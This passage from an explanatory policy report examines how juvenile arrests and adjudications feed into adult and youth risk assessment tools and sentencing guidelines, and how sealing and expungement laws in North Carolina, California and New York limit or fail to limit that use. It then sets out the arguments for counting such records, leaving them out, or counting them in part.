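The risk tool is stricter than the guidelines in one respect, because it may count adjudications that have expired. For example, if a 30-year-old's only adjudication was for a felony at 16, it stopped affecting his prior record score when he turned 25, but it can still add to his risk score.

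A score below 5 is low risk (about 18 percent of people), 5 to 11 is typical (about 78 percent) and 12 or more is high (about 4 percent). The judge doesn't see these labels. According to the Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument recommendation*, a low or high score adds the phrase "Additional Information Recommended" to the sentencing form, while a typical score adds nothing.

Under this design, a juvenile adjudication can have opposite effects on two people. If it raises someone's score from 11 to 12, the tool prompts the judge to ask for a fuller report. Raising a score from 4 to 5 removes that prompt, so the judge may not learn that the person is a good candidate for an alternative to jail. If the score stays between 5 and 11, the adjudication has no effect through this tool, though it may still count in the guidelines.

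The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2019) reports that students at Carnegie Mellon University tested the commission's risk scale on past cases. When they split 45,852 people into two nearly equal groups by score, 52 percent of the higher-scoring group reoffended, compared with 15 percent of the lower-scoring group. The students thought the high-risk predictions were wrong too often and recommended using the tool only to identify low-risk people. The commission then kept both ends of the scale but raised the cut-off for high risk from 10 to 12, which shrank the high-risk group from about 16 percent to less than 5 percent. Fewer people are now close enough to the cut-off for a juvenile adjudication to push them over it.

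### How guideline points reach a federal prison tool

A juvenile record can also enter a risk tool through another scoring system. The Federal Bureau of Prisons uses PATTERN to estimate prisoners' risk of reoffending. Its form for men has an item called "criminal history points", which can add as many as 40 points to the general score and 15 to the violence score.

PATTERN's criminal history points come from the federal sentencing guidelines, which have long given 1 or 2 points for some juvenile sentences from the five years before the current offence. On PATTERN, 0 or 1 criminal history points add nothing to the general score, and 2 or 3 add 8. A man under 26 whose only history is a recent juvenile sentence worth 2 criminal history points therefore has 8 added to his score, even though juvenile records do not appear on the form. His age adds another 35.

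### COMPAS and the ProPublica data

COMPAS is a commercial tool that courts and corrections agencies have used for bail, sentencing and supervision. Its developer, Equivant (formerly Northpointe), has never published the full weights, so outsiders cannot calculate a score by hand as they can with the PSA.

A COMPAS questionnaire that the news organisation ProPublica published in 2016 includes questions about how many juvenile felony arrests a person has had and how many times a court has sent them to a juvenile institution. The questionnaire is used for many scales, so these answers don't necessarily affect the score for reoffending. According to Northpointe's guide for practitioners, the score for violent reoffending is a weighted sum of current age, age at first arrest, history of violence, history of breaking the rules of supervision, and problems with work and education. So although COMPAS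 is secret, it is not especially complex, and is closer to a point scale than to a modern AI system.

ProPublica also published the COMPAS scores and criminal records of more than 7,000 people in Broward County, Florida. The file has separate columns for juvenile felonies, juvenile misdemeanors and other juvenile offences. Researchers often use these columns to train their own models and compare the predictions with COMPAS. Such a model may depend heavily on juvenile felonies, but the columns are not a list of COMPAS's inputs, so this does not show whether COMPAS uses juvenile felonies or how much weight it gives them.

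Oregon's Public Safety Checklist, which uses age at first arrest, is also hard to score by hand, although its inputs are public. The National Criminal Justice Association described an automated tool with 31 items in each scale, 14 of which combine two measures. An input in a combined item has no fixed number of points, because its effect depends on the other measure.

### Tools for young people

Juvenile courts and probation departments have their own risk tools, and most of these count earlier juvenile cases directly. The PA Council of Chief Juvenile Probation Officers' *Pennsylvania Detention Risk Assessment Instrument* (2020) helps staff decide whether to hold a young person until the hearing. A score of 0 to 9 means release, 10 to 14 means an alternative such as electronic monitoring, and 15 or more means detention. Staff can override the result with a supervisor's approval.

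The item for earlier cases covers only the past 18 months. It adds 6 points for two or more felony findings, 4 for one, 3 for two or more misdemeanor findings and 1 for a single misdemeanor finding. A consent decree, a form of court supervision without an adjudication, also adds 1.

The same case can count twice, however, because being on probation adds points under another item. Suppose police arrest a 16-year-old for a third-degree felony, worth 7 points. If he has no history, he goes home. If a court adjudicated him for another felony six months ago and he is still on probation for it, he gets 4 more points for the finding and 4 for the probation, which brings his total to 15, and the tool recommends detention. After the fight in the park, a 15-year-old with no earlier cases would get 3 points for a second-degree misdemeanor and go home.

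Pennsylvania's detention tool counts a teenager's adjudication for only 18 months, but the state's sentencing tool may still count it when he is 30. The detention tool covers the short time before a hearing, when recent events may be more informative, while the sentencing tool covers the next three years.

Not every Pennsylvania county has used the detention tool. The *Pennsylvania Detention Risk Assessment Instrument Revalidation Study* (Commonwealth of Pennsylvania, 2025) covered 41 counties that used it from 2020 to 2022. All of the state's juvenile probation departments will have to use it starting in the 2027–28 fiscal year, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania (2026).

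Other youth tools define juvenile history differently. The Alabama Department of Youth Services' *Model Risk Assessment Instrument* (2026) scores age at first referral to juvenile court intake. A first referral at 16 or older subtracts a point, while one at 14 or 15 leaves the score unchanged. As worded, the item uses the first referral even if intake officers later dismissed it. In California, the Orange County Probation Department's *Custody Intake Risk Assessment Instrument* (2022) counts earlier adjudications but leaves out any case that a court has sealed.

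*Creation and Validation of the Ohio Youth Assessment System (OYAS)* describes Ohio's five youth tools, one each for diversion, detention, disposition, residential placement and the return home. The designers made separate tools because staff need to know different things about a young person at each stage. Michigan has adopted Ohio's detention tool.

### The tools side by side

| Tool | Decision | Juvenile item | Points |
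|---|---|---|---|
| Public Safety Assessment | Bail | None, but adult convictions from before 18 count | 0 |
| Indiana pretrial tool | Bail and pretrial supervision | Age at first arrest; no rule on juvenile arrests | 1 of 9 if under 33 |
| Ohio pretrial tool | Bail | Age at first arrest | 1 if under 32 |
| Colorado pretrial tool (2013) | Bail | Age at first arrest | Up to 15 of 82 |
| Indiana Community Supervision Tool | Probation and parole | Most serious arrest under 18 | 1 or 2 of 49 |
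| STRONG-R | Correctional supervision | Juvenile record section; age at first conviction | Differs by scale |
| Pennsylvania sentencing guidelines | Sentence | Certain adjudications from age 14 | Can raise the category, from 0 to as high as 4 |
| Pennsylvania Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument | Whether to recommend more information before sentencing | Adjudications in the prior record score, sometimes including expired ones | Part of an 18-point scale |
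| PATTERN (men's form) | Federal prison | Criminal history points, which can include juvenile sentences | Up to 40 general, 15 violent, for the whole item |
| COMPAS | Bail, sentence, supervision | Age at first arrest in the violence score; juvenile arrests on the questionnaire | Weights secret |
| Pennsylvania youth detention tool | Detention before a juvenile hearing | Adjudications and consent decrees in the past 18 months | 0 to 6, with detention at a total of 15 |
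| Alabama youth risk tool | Juvenile court cases | Age at first referral | −1 if 16 or older, 0 if 14 or 15 |

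## How sealed and expunged records can still affect a score

Suppose a court has sealed the 22-year-old's arrest at 15. Depending on the state, a probation officer or judge might still be able to read the file. Another office might also still have a copy, or he might mention the arrest in an interview.

### Confidential, sealed and expunged

A confidential record is closed to the public but open to certain officials. Every juvenile court file in North Carolina starts out confidential. Under the North Carolina General Assembly's *Juvenile court records* statute, prosecutors, juvenile court counsellors and some adult probation officers can read a file without asking a judge.

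Sealing a juvenile record removes most access to it. A North Carolina judge can tell the clerk to put any part of a file in an envelope marked "SEALED: MAY BE EXAMINED ONLY BY ORDER OF THE COURT". The record still exists, but even the prosecutor needs a court order to see it.

Expungement goes further than sealing and aims to erase the record, but some information can remain. A North Carolina expungement order covers court and police records of the adjudication, including references to the arrest. But under the North Carolina General Assembly's *Expunction of records of juveniles alleged or adjudicated delinquent and undisciplined*, the court system keeps a confidential list of people who received one. Judges may check whether a defendant is on it. A name on the list shows that the person had a juvenile case, but not the charge or age a risk tool would need.

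States differ widely in which records they close. Around 2014, an article in the Juvenile Justice Information Exchange described Arizona's juvenile records as publicly available. New Mexico sealed records automatically when a case closed, and Hawaii expunged only arrests that had not led to an adjudication. Juvenile Law Center's *Failed Policies, Forfeited Futures* (2020), a review of state laws by an advocacy group, found some reform since 2014 but said gaps in protection were still widespread.

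A closed record could reach a score in five ways:

| Route | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The law lets officials read the sealed record | Documented for a youth tool in San Diego County |
| An interviewer asks about age at first arrest | The question is documented; its effect on someone with a sealed record is only possible |
| An agency keeps an old copy | Documented in a New York court report; only possible for a score |
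| An adult guideline score counted the record before a court sealed it | Only possible |
| The tool's designers used the record in their data | Only possible |

### North Carolina's rules for bail and probation

North Carolina lets police, magistrates, prosecutors and judges use a juvenile adjudication when they decide on pretrial release or a plea deal, but only if four conditions hold:

- The new charge is a felony or a Class A1 misdemeanor, the most serious kind of misdemeanor.
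- The defendant was under 21 at the time of the alleged offence.
- The adjudication was also for a felony or a Class A1 misdemeanor.
- The adjudication came after the defendant turned 13.

The 22-year-old is too old for this rule, and he has an arrest but no adjudication. A 20-year-old charged with a felony who had a felony adjudication at 15 would meet all four conditions. If the court used the PSA, the adjudication would still not affect his score, but the judge could consider it separately when deciding bail.

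The probation rule relates more directly to risk assessment. If someone is on probation for an offence committed before 25, the supervising officer may read any felony adjudication "for the purpose of assessing risk related to supervision". This would include a felony adjudication at 15, but not the arrest at 15. The statute doesn't specify a tool. The officer must destroy any copies within 30 days after probation ends.

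Both rules concern confidential records. If a judge has sealed part of the file, officials need a court order to open it.

North Carolina changed its bail law in 2025 but left these limits in place. *Iryna’s Law and Pretrial Release* (Bromell, 2026) explains that since December 1, 2025, officials setting bail have had to obtain a criminal history report and consider the defendant's whole criminal history. The earlier law required them to consider only convictions. The juvenile records statute lists no amendment after 2021, so its conditions on age and offence still apply. The North Carolina General Assembly's *House Bill 377* (2026), a bill on juvenile court records that the governor vetoed in August, concerned abuse, neglect and emancipation cases.

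### California's exceptions for sealed cases

In California, a court must seal a juvenile case when the young person satisfactorily completes probation or the court dismisses the petition. The main exception is for serious offences, such as robbery, committed at 14 or older. After sealing, the law treats the arrest and the case as if they had never happened.

Officials can still open these sealed records for some purposes. Counsel Stack's *§ 786*, which reproduces the statute as amended in 2025, lists the exceptions. For example, if a juvenile court finds that a young person with a sealed record has committed a new felony, the probation department, the lawyers and the court may read that record to choose a suitable disposition.

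None of the statute's exceptions covers bail or ordinary sentencing in adult court. *California Juvenile Record Sealing* (Ivens-Duran, 2025), a guide for people with juvenile records, lists adult sentencing as a permitted use, but the statute does not.

San Diego County probation officers sometimes have to use sealed cases when they score young people on a risk tool, the San Diego Risk and Resiliency Checkup II. The county probation department's *Accessing, Inspecting, and Utilizing Records Sealed by The Court* (2023) covers five situations in which officers may open a sealed case. They must use the information in the score in two of them, both of which involve choosing a disposition after a new felony. They leave it out in the other three, such as deciding whether to transfer a case to adult court.

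The department concluded that the sealed case belongs in the score because state law lets officers use the case to choose a disposition, and the score affects the disposition they recommend. An agency could make the same argument wherever the law lets officials read a sealed record for a decision that a risk tool informs. But Orange County's youth detention tool leaves sealed cases out, and San Diego's rule is for a youth tool, so it does not show that any adult tool counts them.

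A different California law sometimes allows courts to seal records of serious offences committed at 14 or older. Even then, officials may use the record when they charge or sentence the person for a later felony, according to California Courts' *Comparison of the Juvenile Delinquency Sealing Statutes* (2017). They may also use it to prove a "strike", an earlier serious offence that can lengthen a new sentence. Courts can destroy most other sealed juvenile files when the person turns 38 but must keep these records.

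A newer California law makes sealing easier by requiring probation officers to ask the court to seal a person's juvenile cases once the person is at least 18 and has left the juvenile court's supervision. The court must agree unless the person has since been convicted of a felony or a misdemeanor "involving moral turpitude", such as theft. The person need not have completed probation successfully. *Juvenile Law* (2026), the Judicial Council of California's proposal for 2027 court forms, lists only three situations in which officials may open these records. The courts' current information sheet lists 12 for the older law.

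### New York and the problem of leftover copies

When New York judges set bail, they must consider juvenile adjudications for which the state keeps fingerprint records, according to the statute published by the New York State Senate. The state generally keeps these records after a felony adjudication and destroys them if the case ends any other way. The 22-year-old's arrest would therefore not count.

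At sentencing, a judge in adult court may also consider family court records unless they are sealed, according to FindLaw's *Use of records in other courts*. The bail provision has no exception for sealed records, although New York's sealing law separately bars agencies from making them available to "any person or public or private agency".

Sealing works only if every office that holds a copy follows the order. In *Alonzo M. v. Prob. Dept* (New York Court of Appeals, 1988), a boy on probation for robbery had missed appointments and school, and the family court asked the probation department for an updated report. The department listed four earlier arrests and mentioned two newer ones, although all six cases had ended in the boy's favour and their records were sealed. It argued that it had broken no rule because the details came from its own files, not the court's.

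The judges ruled four to three against the department. The majority called the separate files a "Big-Brother-like evasion" of the law and suggested that the practice had affected many other young people. The dissenters thought a family court needed to know a young person's full history to choose the right level of supervision. The case shows that leftover copies can reach a judge, but it involved a written report rather than a risk score.

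A New York State Assembly bill, *An act to amend the family court act* (2025), would replace sealing with expungement. Agencies would have to destroy their copies, including fingerprints from felony adjudications. Probation departments could keep a sealed copy only until the person turned 18 or finished probation.

Copies of sealed records can survive in California too. Police and probation departments there have up to five years to destroy sealed files, and Ivens-Duran warned that the paperwork sometimes does not reach every agency. The FBI also builds its own rap sheets from information the states send, and California's rules do not bind federal agencies, so a court elsewhere that ran an FBI check might see an arrest that California had sealed.

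Eaddy and Shah write in *Future Interrupted* that private background-check companies also hold juvenile records. Those copies affect hiring more than they affect risk scores, because staff who score defendants work mostly from official databases.

### Interviews, old scores and old data

The majority in *Alonzo M.* allowed courts to hear about the events behind a sealed case if the information came from a source other than the sealed record. One such source is the defendant, as when Indiana's pretrial staff ask how old he was at his first arrest.

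Suppose the 46-year-old was arrested at 15 in California, which sealed the record, and Indiana police have now arrested him for the first time as an adult. If he says he was first arrested at 15, his answer could add a point. If he relies on California's rule that a sealed arrest is treated as if it never happened, he can say this is his first arrest and get 0. His score could depend on whether he knows the rule. San Diego limits which reports may contain sealed information that comes up in an interview, but that procedure covers its youth cases.

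A record could also affect a score through a calculation made before the record was sealed. For example, a federal judge might include a recent juvenile sentence in a man's criminal history points, and a state court might seal the juvenile case a year later. If prison staff copied the old total into PATTERN, the sealed case could still raise his score unless someone corrected the total.

Designers of risk tools may use sealed records too. *Welfare and Institutions Code section 787*, published by Public.Law, allows California courts to open them for research on juvenile justice if the researchers protect people's identities. Designers may also have collected records before courts sealed them. Suppose 40 percent of people with a juvenile adjudication in their data had a new arrest, compared with 20 percent of people without one, so they gave the adjudication 2 points. Someone whose adjudication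 is now sealed would not get those points, but his old record would have helped determine how many points people with open records get.

None of this shows that COMPAS, PATTERN or any other named adult tool has used sealed records, either in its design or in a person's score.

### Who gets a record closed

Sealing could increase the Black-white ratio in juvenile records if courts seal a larger share of white people's records. Suppose that 300 of every 10,000 Black adults and 100 of every 10,000 white adults have a juvenile adjudication, a ratio of 3. If courts seal 40 percent of each group's records, 180 and 60 remain, and the ratio is still 3. If they seal 20 percent of the Black group's records and 40 percent of the white group's, 240 and 60 remain, and the ratio rises to 4, although the absolute gap shrinks from 200 to 180.

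Several of the rules for expungement might make access unequal. In North Carolina, a person must be at least 18 and must wait 18 months after leaving the juvenile court's supervision before petitioning to expunge an adjudication. The petition must include sworn statements vouching for the applicant's character from two people who are not related to the applicant or to each other. The district attorney can object. Adjudications for the most serious felonies are not eligible, and nearly any later conviction disqualifies the applicant.

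In New York, a person usually must file a motion with the court to seal an adjudication and generally cannot do so before turning 18, according to FindLaw's *Motion to seal after a finding*.

Californians who want to check their state rap sheet before applying must have their fingerprints taken. The state can waive its own fee, but many fingerprinting businesses charge a separate fee that the state cannot waive. These steps are easier for people with money, a lawyer or a local legal clinic.

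Unequal policing can also lead to unequal access to sealing, because a later conviction can prevent someone from sealing a juvenile record. If police are more likely to arrest Black people than white people for the same conduct, Black people will be more likely to have such a conviction. In California, for example, a shoplifting conviction would probably stop the 22-year-old from sealing the record of his arrest at 15 unless he first got relief from that conviction.

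His arrest is also harder to seal than some adjudications. California's automatic process covers cases that went to court and some that ended in diversion, but someone who was arrested and released without court or diversion may have to apply for sealing. Ivens-Duran included a sample rap sheet that still showed an arrest at 14 12 years later, even though prosecutors had dropped all five charges for lack of evidence. Staff using a tool that counts age at first arrest could enter 14 from that sheet.

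Advocates have argued that these barriers fall hardest on Black youth. Juvenile Law Center (2020) wrote that costly and inaccessible sealing compounds discrimination in education, jobs and housing. Keats, in *Juvenile Records Laws Must Be Reformed to Prevent Ongoing Racism*, made a similar argument, citing Black youths' large share of arrests and court referrals. Those figures don't measure who gets a record sealed. Testing the claim would require comparing how many people in each group are ineligible because of their offence or a later conviction, how many eligible people apply, and how many applicants succeed.

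## Three views on counting juvenile records

Whether a juvenile record stays open depends on state law, paperwork and whether the person applied to close it. If officials can still see the record, someone has to decide whether it should count against the person as an adult. Most of the arguments came up in two recent disputes, one federal and one in Washington State, over the points that sentencing guidelines give for a person's record.

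The federal dispute began in December 2023, when the US Sentencing Commission, which writes the federal guidelines, proposed changing how they treat offences committed before 18. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Public Data Presentation Proposed Amendment on Youthful Individuals* (2024), the existing rule gave 2 points for some juvenile sentences of 60 days or more. Shorter ones could add 1. The Commission offered three options:

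- give no juvenile sentence more than 1 point
- give juvenile sentences no points, but let judges cite them as a reason to depart from the recommended range
- give no points for any offence before 18, even if an adult court convicted the person

In April 2024, the U.S. Sentencing Commission instead approved an amendment revising the guidelines' statement on how age matters at sentencing, according to its *2024 Amendments in Brief* (2024).

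Washington used to add juvenile felonies to an adult's "offender score", the point total behind the standard sentence. A 2023 law ended the automatic points, but the ACLU of Washington notes that judges can still consider a juvenile record. Debate over the issue continues in the state. BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, lists a bill to help people already in prison as dead in March 2026. KIRO 7's *Proposed WA bill would remove juvenile offenses from 'Three Strikes' convictions* (2026) describes another bill, on the law that imposes a life sentence after a third serious crime.

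### Count them

The U.S. Department of Justice (2024) opposed all three federal options. Matthew Graves, then the US Attorney for the District of Columbia, defended that position at the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Public Hearing on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Sentencing Guidelines* (2024). In Washington State, associations of prosecutors, of sheriffs and police chiefs, and of superior court judges spoke against the change, according to the legislature's *House Bill Report HB 1324* (2023). The legal scholars Funk and Polsby made a fuller argument in *The Problem of Lemons and Why We Must Retain Juvenile Crime Records* (1998).

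Their shared case starts with prediction:

1. Most young people who break the law stop, but a few go on committing serious crimes for years.
2. Someone who offended early and repeatedly is more likely to be one of those few.
3. A 19-year-old has been an adult for only a year or so, and his juvenile record may be the only evidence about which way he is heading.
4. A judge or a tool that ignores the record will therefore miss some of the most dangerous defendants.

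Graves told the Commission that judges have to try to work out whether a defendant with a juvenile record is leaving crime behind or will go on to kill someone in his early thirties. He accepted that juvenile records are less reliable in some places than in others, but he objected to throwing out all the data just because some of it is flawed.

The second premise is a factual claim about prediction, and the evidence on it comes later. The third gets weaker as the defendant gets older. The 22-year-old has about four years of adult history, including a conviction and a missed court date, while a 46-year-old has 28 years. So the argument supports counting juvenile records for very young adults but gives little support to an item like age at first arrest, which can add points to a 46-year-old's score for an arrest in 1995.

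Funk and Polsby's own argument is about what judges do when the record is missing. They borrowed it from the economist George Akerlof's account of the used car market. A buyer who can't tell a good car from a bad one (a "lemon") offers a price somewhere in between, so the owner of the good car gets too little and the owner of the lemon too much. A judge in a state that destroys juvenile records has a similar problem. He wants to treat first offenders more gently than repeat offenders but can't tell which kind of 19-year-old he has in front of him, so he will sentence real first offenders too harshly and repeat offenders too leniently. He may also rely on things he can see, such as race and apparent wealth. Funk and Polsby concluded that erasing records helps young people who broke the law and harms those who didn't, especially those who are Black, Hispanic or poor.

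As a hypothetical example, suppose a judge would give a first offender 6 months and a repeat offender 24. If he believes that one in five defendants is a repeat offender but can't tell which, he gives everyone the average of 9.6 months, and each first offender serves 3.6 extra months. If he believes the share is 30 percent among Black defendants and 10 percent among white defendants, and uses those shares in sentencing, a Black first offender gets 11.4 months and a white one gets 7.8.

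This is a serious argument against destroying juvenile records, but a weaker argument for including them in a score. Judges in Washington no longer have automatic points for juvenile records, but they can still open the file and see who is a first offender. The argument also assumes that a juvenile record reflects past conduct as reliably as a car's service history reflects its upkeep. If police book Black teenagers more readily than white ones for the same conduct, some Black teenagers will have worse records than white teenagers who behaved the same way. Judges also cannot lawfully sentence by race, but Funk and Polsby were predicting what judges would do, consciously or not, and their prediction could be right even if the judges were not justified.

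The two scholars limited their claim to "serious and repeated criminal conduct" and acknowledged that erasing records of isolated or minor acts may do no harm. They wrote when some criminologists thought juvenile arrests for violent crime might more than double by 2010, but juvenile arrests fell steeply instead. The decline makes the problem less urgent than they believed, but it doesn't weaken their reasoning about missing information.

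Another argument for counting juvenile records is that it deters juvenile crime. Funk and Polsby reasoned that people behave well partly to keep a good name, so a state that clears teenagers' records at 18 gives them less reason to behave. Graves worried that dropping the points would lead young people in Washington, DC, to think that the federal government also ignores serious juvenile crimes. Both arguments depend on 15-year-olds thinking about how a court might treat them at 22. Opponents of counting generally doubt that they do, because they think poor foresight is a large part of what distinguishes teenagers from adults.

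Opponents of the Washington State bill also argued that the state had limited the number of teenagers it moves to adult court partly on the understanding that their juvenile felonies would add points if they offended again. If a legislature then dropped those points, prosecutors might want more of those teenagers in adult court. The opponents added that the old rule was already mild because it counted only offences that would be felonies for an adult, scored most of them at half the adult rate, and allowed them to lapse after a long period without crime.

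### Leave them out

Levick (2024) states this view most clearly in *Statement of Marsha L. Levick*. Levick, the chief legal officer of Juvenile Law Center, asked the Commission to give no points for anything a person did before 18, as did Gabriela Leija, a federal public defender in Wisconsin. Durbin (2024), then chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, preferred the option that dropped juvenile sentences but kept points for convictions in adult court. Public defenders and the ACLU supported Washington's bill. André Peñalver of the Pierce County Superior Court also supported it, although the state's association of superior court judges opposed it.

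They also argue that a fair tool should raise a person's score only for his own conduct, whereas a juvenile record also reflects where police patrol and whom they decide to book. If officers book Black teenagers more readily for the same conduct, some Black adults will have points that white adults with the same past do not, and the tool treats them unfairly. People who build and study these tools recognise the problem. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017), a survey of statistical fairness, notes that a prior record can carry forward earlier unjust treatment, even in a tool that leaves out race.

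Supporters of counting juvenile records point out that adult arrests and convictions come from the same police. If differential enforcement were enough reason to exclude juvenile records, it would also be enough to exclude most of the PSA's inputs. Excluding only juvenile records therefore requires a reason that applies especially to them.

Youth itself might be that reason. In three decisions between 2005 and 2012, the US Supreme Court barred the death penalty and limited life sentences without parole for crimes committed before 18. Levick drew on the Court's explanation that teenagers have immature judgment, give in more easily to pressure and have characters that are still forming. She argues, roughly, that courts should not use a juvenile offense to lengthen a sentence years later, because punishment should depend on blame and teenagers are less to blame than adults for the same act.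 She adds that what teenagers did also reveals less about who they will become.

*Young and Dangerous*, a comment in the *Michigan Law Review*, points out that youth usually counts in a defendant's favour at sentencing but raises his score on many risk tools. Some tools add more points the younger a child was when police first arrested him, even though the law considers younger children less blameworthy.

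This is not a contradiction if blame and risk are separate. A 15-year-old can be less blameworthy than an adult and still more likely to be arrested again. A bail judge is not supposed to punish, so the argument from blame has little force there. It is strongest at sentencing, where a single score can affect a decision about both blame and risk.

The Supreme Court's cases also concerned the harshest penalties for crimes committed by minors, whereas the 22-year-old is an adult facing a sentence for last week's shoplifting. Supporters of Washington's bill said that juvenile points punish people twice for what they did as children, as did the ACLU of Washington. The usual reply is that the whole sentence is for the new crime, which is worse because the person had already been warned. Whether a warning at 15 should count as much as one at 30 is a moral question. Stephen Morse, a professor of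 law and psychiatry, told the Commission that he favoured more leniency for young offenders, but that science can't determine how much is just. Graves added that immaturity can't fully explain violent crime, since nearly all teenagers are immature and very few commit it.

Another reason to treat juvenile records differently is that juvenile courts follow different procedures:

| | Juvenile court | Adult criminal court |
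|---|---|---|
| Original purpose | Help and reform | Punishment, among other aims |
| Who decides the facts | Usually a judge alone | A jury, if the charge is serious and the defendant wants one |
| Notice of the charges, a lawyer, questioning of witnesses, right to silence | Yes, since *In re Gault* in 1967 | Yes |
| Standard of proof for an offence | Beyond reasonable doubt, since 1970 | Beyond reasonable doubt |
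| Length of custody | Often open-ended and fitted to the young person | Usually a fixed term or range |
| Public access | Often restricted | Generally open |

In 1971 the Supreme Court declined to require juries in juvenile court. The leading opinion feared that they would put an end to the hope of "an intimate, informal protective proceeding". Some states allow them anyway. Washington does not unless it tries the minor as an adult, according to InvestigateWest's *WA bill that would reduce sentences for inmates with juvenile felonies*. The procedural argument then goes like this:

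1. The law excuses juvenile courts from using juries because those courts exist to help young people.
2. Counting an adjudication toward a longer adult sentence turns it into a basis for punishment.
3. The state should therefore either offer a jury or stop counting the adjudication.

Levick gave further reasons to distrust the findings. Young people are more likely to confess falsely, and a judge who sits alone may see little use in hearing experts. The length of a juvenile sentence is also a poor guide to the seriousness of the offence, because judges fit the sentence to the child. A boy adjudicated for rape might spend less time in custody than one adjudicated for theft. Supporters of the Washington bill said that teenagers accept deals to avoid confinement without knowing that the adjudication could lengthen an adult sentence. Some juvenile prosecutors told The Appeal, a criminal justice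 news outlet, that the points an adjudication could later add gave them a reason to file extra charges.

A supporter of counting could answer that most adult convictions come from guilty pleas, so no jury heard those cases either. But an adult who pleads guilty gives up his right to a jury trial, and the threat of a trial may get him a better deal. The argument against counting is also much stronger for arrests than for adjudications, because an adjudication requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt, while an arrest requires no hearing. An arrest is enough for a point on Indiana's probation tool.

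The same behaviour can leave different records in different states. Levick compared California, which seals many juvenile cases when they close, with Washington, which leaves court files open until the person successfully petitions to seal them. A federal judge may therefore see one defendant's record and not another's. Transfer to adult court also varies by state. Leija explained that Wisconsin sends every 17-year-old to adult court, where her clients faced felony charges for fighting at school or taking a grandmother's car. A rule that ignores juvenile adjudications but counts adult convictions would still count any resulting convictions. This is why Leija and Levick wanted to exclude everything from before age 18. Graves instead concluded that judges should look closely at each record's accuracy.

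The argument from confidentiality has the weakest historical support of these, because judges in later criminal cases could usually see the juvenile file. The argument is that juvenile courts promised to protect children from the lasting effects of a criminal record, and that counting the record in adult court breaks that promise. It is stronger for a teenager who admitted an offence because an official told him the case would stay in juvenile court.

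The last argument is that an old disparity gains influence once it is part of a number. A judge who reads that police arrested a boy of 15 after a fight, and that nothing came of it, can decide how much that matters. If the judge sees only a score of 4, he may not know that the arrest helped produce it. *Young and Dangerous* argues that judges give such scores extra weight because they look objective and precise. The law professor Starr (2014), in *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination*, argued that tools not only replace a judge's guess about risk with a better one but also lead judges to care more about risk compared with everything else.

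With a published scale, anyone can work out how many points an arrest adds and whether the points fall unequally, which nobody can do with a judge's private impression. This defence applies to the PSA but not to COMPAS, whose weights are secret.

### Count them in part

Most people in this dispute take a middle position, though not the same one. They reason that juvenile records vary in how reliable they are and how much they reveal about an adult, and that simple rules can separate the better evidence from the worse. They therefore think risk tools should count some juvenile records but not all. For example, a tool should count a 19-year-old's recent adjudication for robbery but not a 40-year-old's dismissed juvenile arrest for a scuffle.

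Pennsylvania's sentencing guidelines follow this logic by excluding arrests and most adjudications from before age 16 and letting the rest expire. In its letter, the Justice Department asked for "a more nuanced approach" than a blanket exclusion but didn't describe one. When a commissioner pressed Graves on this, he mentioned the defendant's maturity compared with others of the same age, the circumstances of the old offence and the accuracy of the record.

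Leija, like Graves, wanted judges to weigh a juvenile record case by case, but they disagreed about where the judge should start. The prosecution has to persuade the judge that the record matters unless it automatically adds points, in which case the defence has to persuade the judge to discount them. A risk tool sets the starting point in every case, which matters a lot when hearings are short and lawyers are busy.

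The middle position has critics on both sides. Levick objected that a flat 1 point still penalises everyone with a countable adjudication. She also expected judges to use any discretion more often, and more severely, against Black, Latino and Indigenous defendants. Keeping only adjudications wouldn't remove the disparity either, since their Black-white ratio is even higher than the one for referrals. On the other side, opponents of Washington's bill complained that it would ignore someone who had offended repeatedly over several years. Expiry dates can also be arbitrary. For example, a felony adjudication might count on the day before a man's 25th birthday but not on the day after.

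Another version keeps the score but limits its use. Butcher and Kretschmar, researchers at Case Western Reserve University, argued in the Juvenile Justice Information Exchange that courts should use young people's risk scores to plan treatment, not to choose sentences. They wanted to keep the tools because the scores help match the amount of treatment to the need, and intensive programmes can harm low-risk youth. The same limit could apply to adults. If a juvenile adjudication could lead only to an offer of counselling or drug treatment, a mistake would do the person less harm.

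Treatment may still have drawbacks for him. It often comes with tests and appointments, and Butcher and Kretschmar noted that people under closer supervision fail probation more often. If he can go to jail for missing a session, the score has indirectly led to punishment. The limit works only if he can refuse the help without a penalty.

### The objection to using any risk tool

Some critics oppose risk tools altogether, so they think the argument over juvenile records is too narrow. Robinson and Koepke (2019) set out this position for tools used in bail decisions in *Civil Rights and Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*. The inputs come from police and court records, and so does the outcome the tools predict, usually a new arrest, so unequal enforcement would affect both. Removing juvenile records would leave the other inputs and the outcome unchanged, and the tool would still reflect unequal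 enforcement.

Robinson and Koepke also argued that bail tools mostly estimate whether a defendant will miss a court date, perhaps because he missed a bus, or be arrested for any offense, when a judge needs to know whether he will flee or hurt someone. Someone must also decide how much risk counts as "high", and they saw this as a moral choice that officials often make out of public view. The advocates they described want to replace scores with simple rules that release most people automatically. Prosecutors could seek detention for only a small group of defendants, each of whom would get a full hearing first.

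Asli Bashir argued in The Regulatory Review's *Pennsylvania's Misguided Sentencing Risk-Assessment Reform* that the state may punish people only for crimes it has proved, so forecasts of future crime should play no part in sentencing. This would rule out using a juvenile record to predict danger even if the prediction were perfect. It wouldn't necessarily rule out the sentencing guidelines' use of the same record, because Pennsylvania treats past offences as a sign of blame as well as risk. The AI Now Institute (2019), which studies the social effects of AI, and a centre at New York University's law school also opposed Pennsylvania's tool. They called criminal history a proxy for race and asked the state to assess what support people need instead of how risky they are.

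Slobogin (2023), a law professor, defends risk tools as a compromise on pretrial detention, which he thinks Americans fear crime too much to abolish. He argues that well-tested tools could keep far more people out of jail and prison without much more crime, if judges normally had to follow the results. He is comparing the tools with what judges do now. Without a tool, a judge may still read the juvenile record and weigh it by instinct.

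If the critics of all risk tools are right, removing juvenile records from a flawed tool might do some harm by making the tool look fixed. But Robinson and Koepke also wanted strict limits on tools wherever courts keep them. Someone who opposes all risk tools can therefore still support removing juvenile records as a second-best step, as long as nobody claims that this fixes the tool.

### The disputed facts

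Evidence can't settle how much a 15-year-old deserves blame or whether a state may punish people for what they might do. Each view also depends on claims about the world, however, and four questions matter most:

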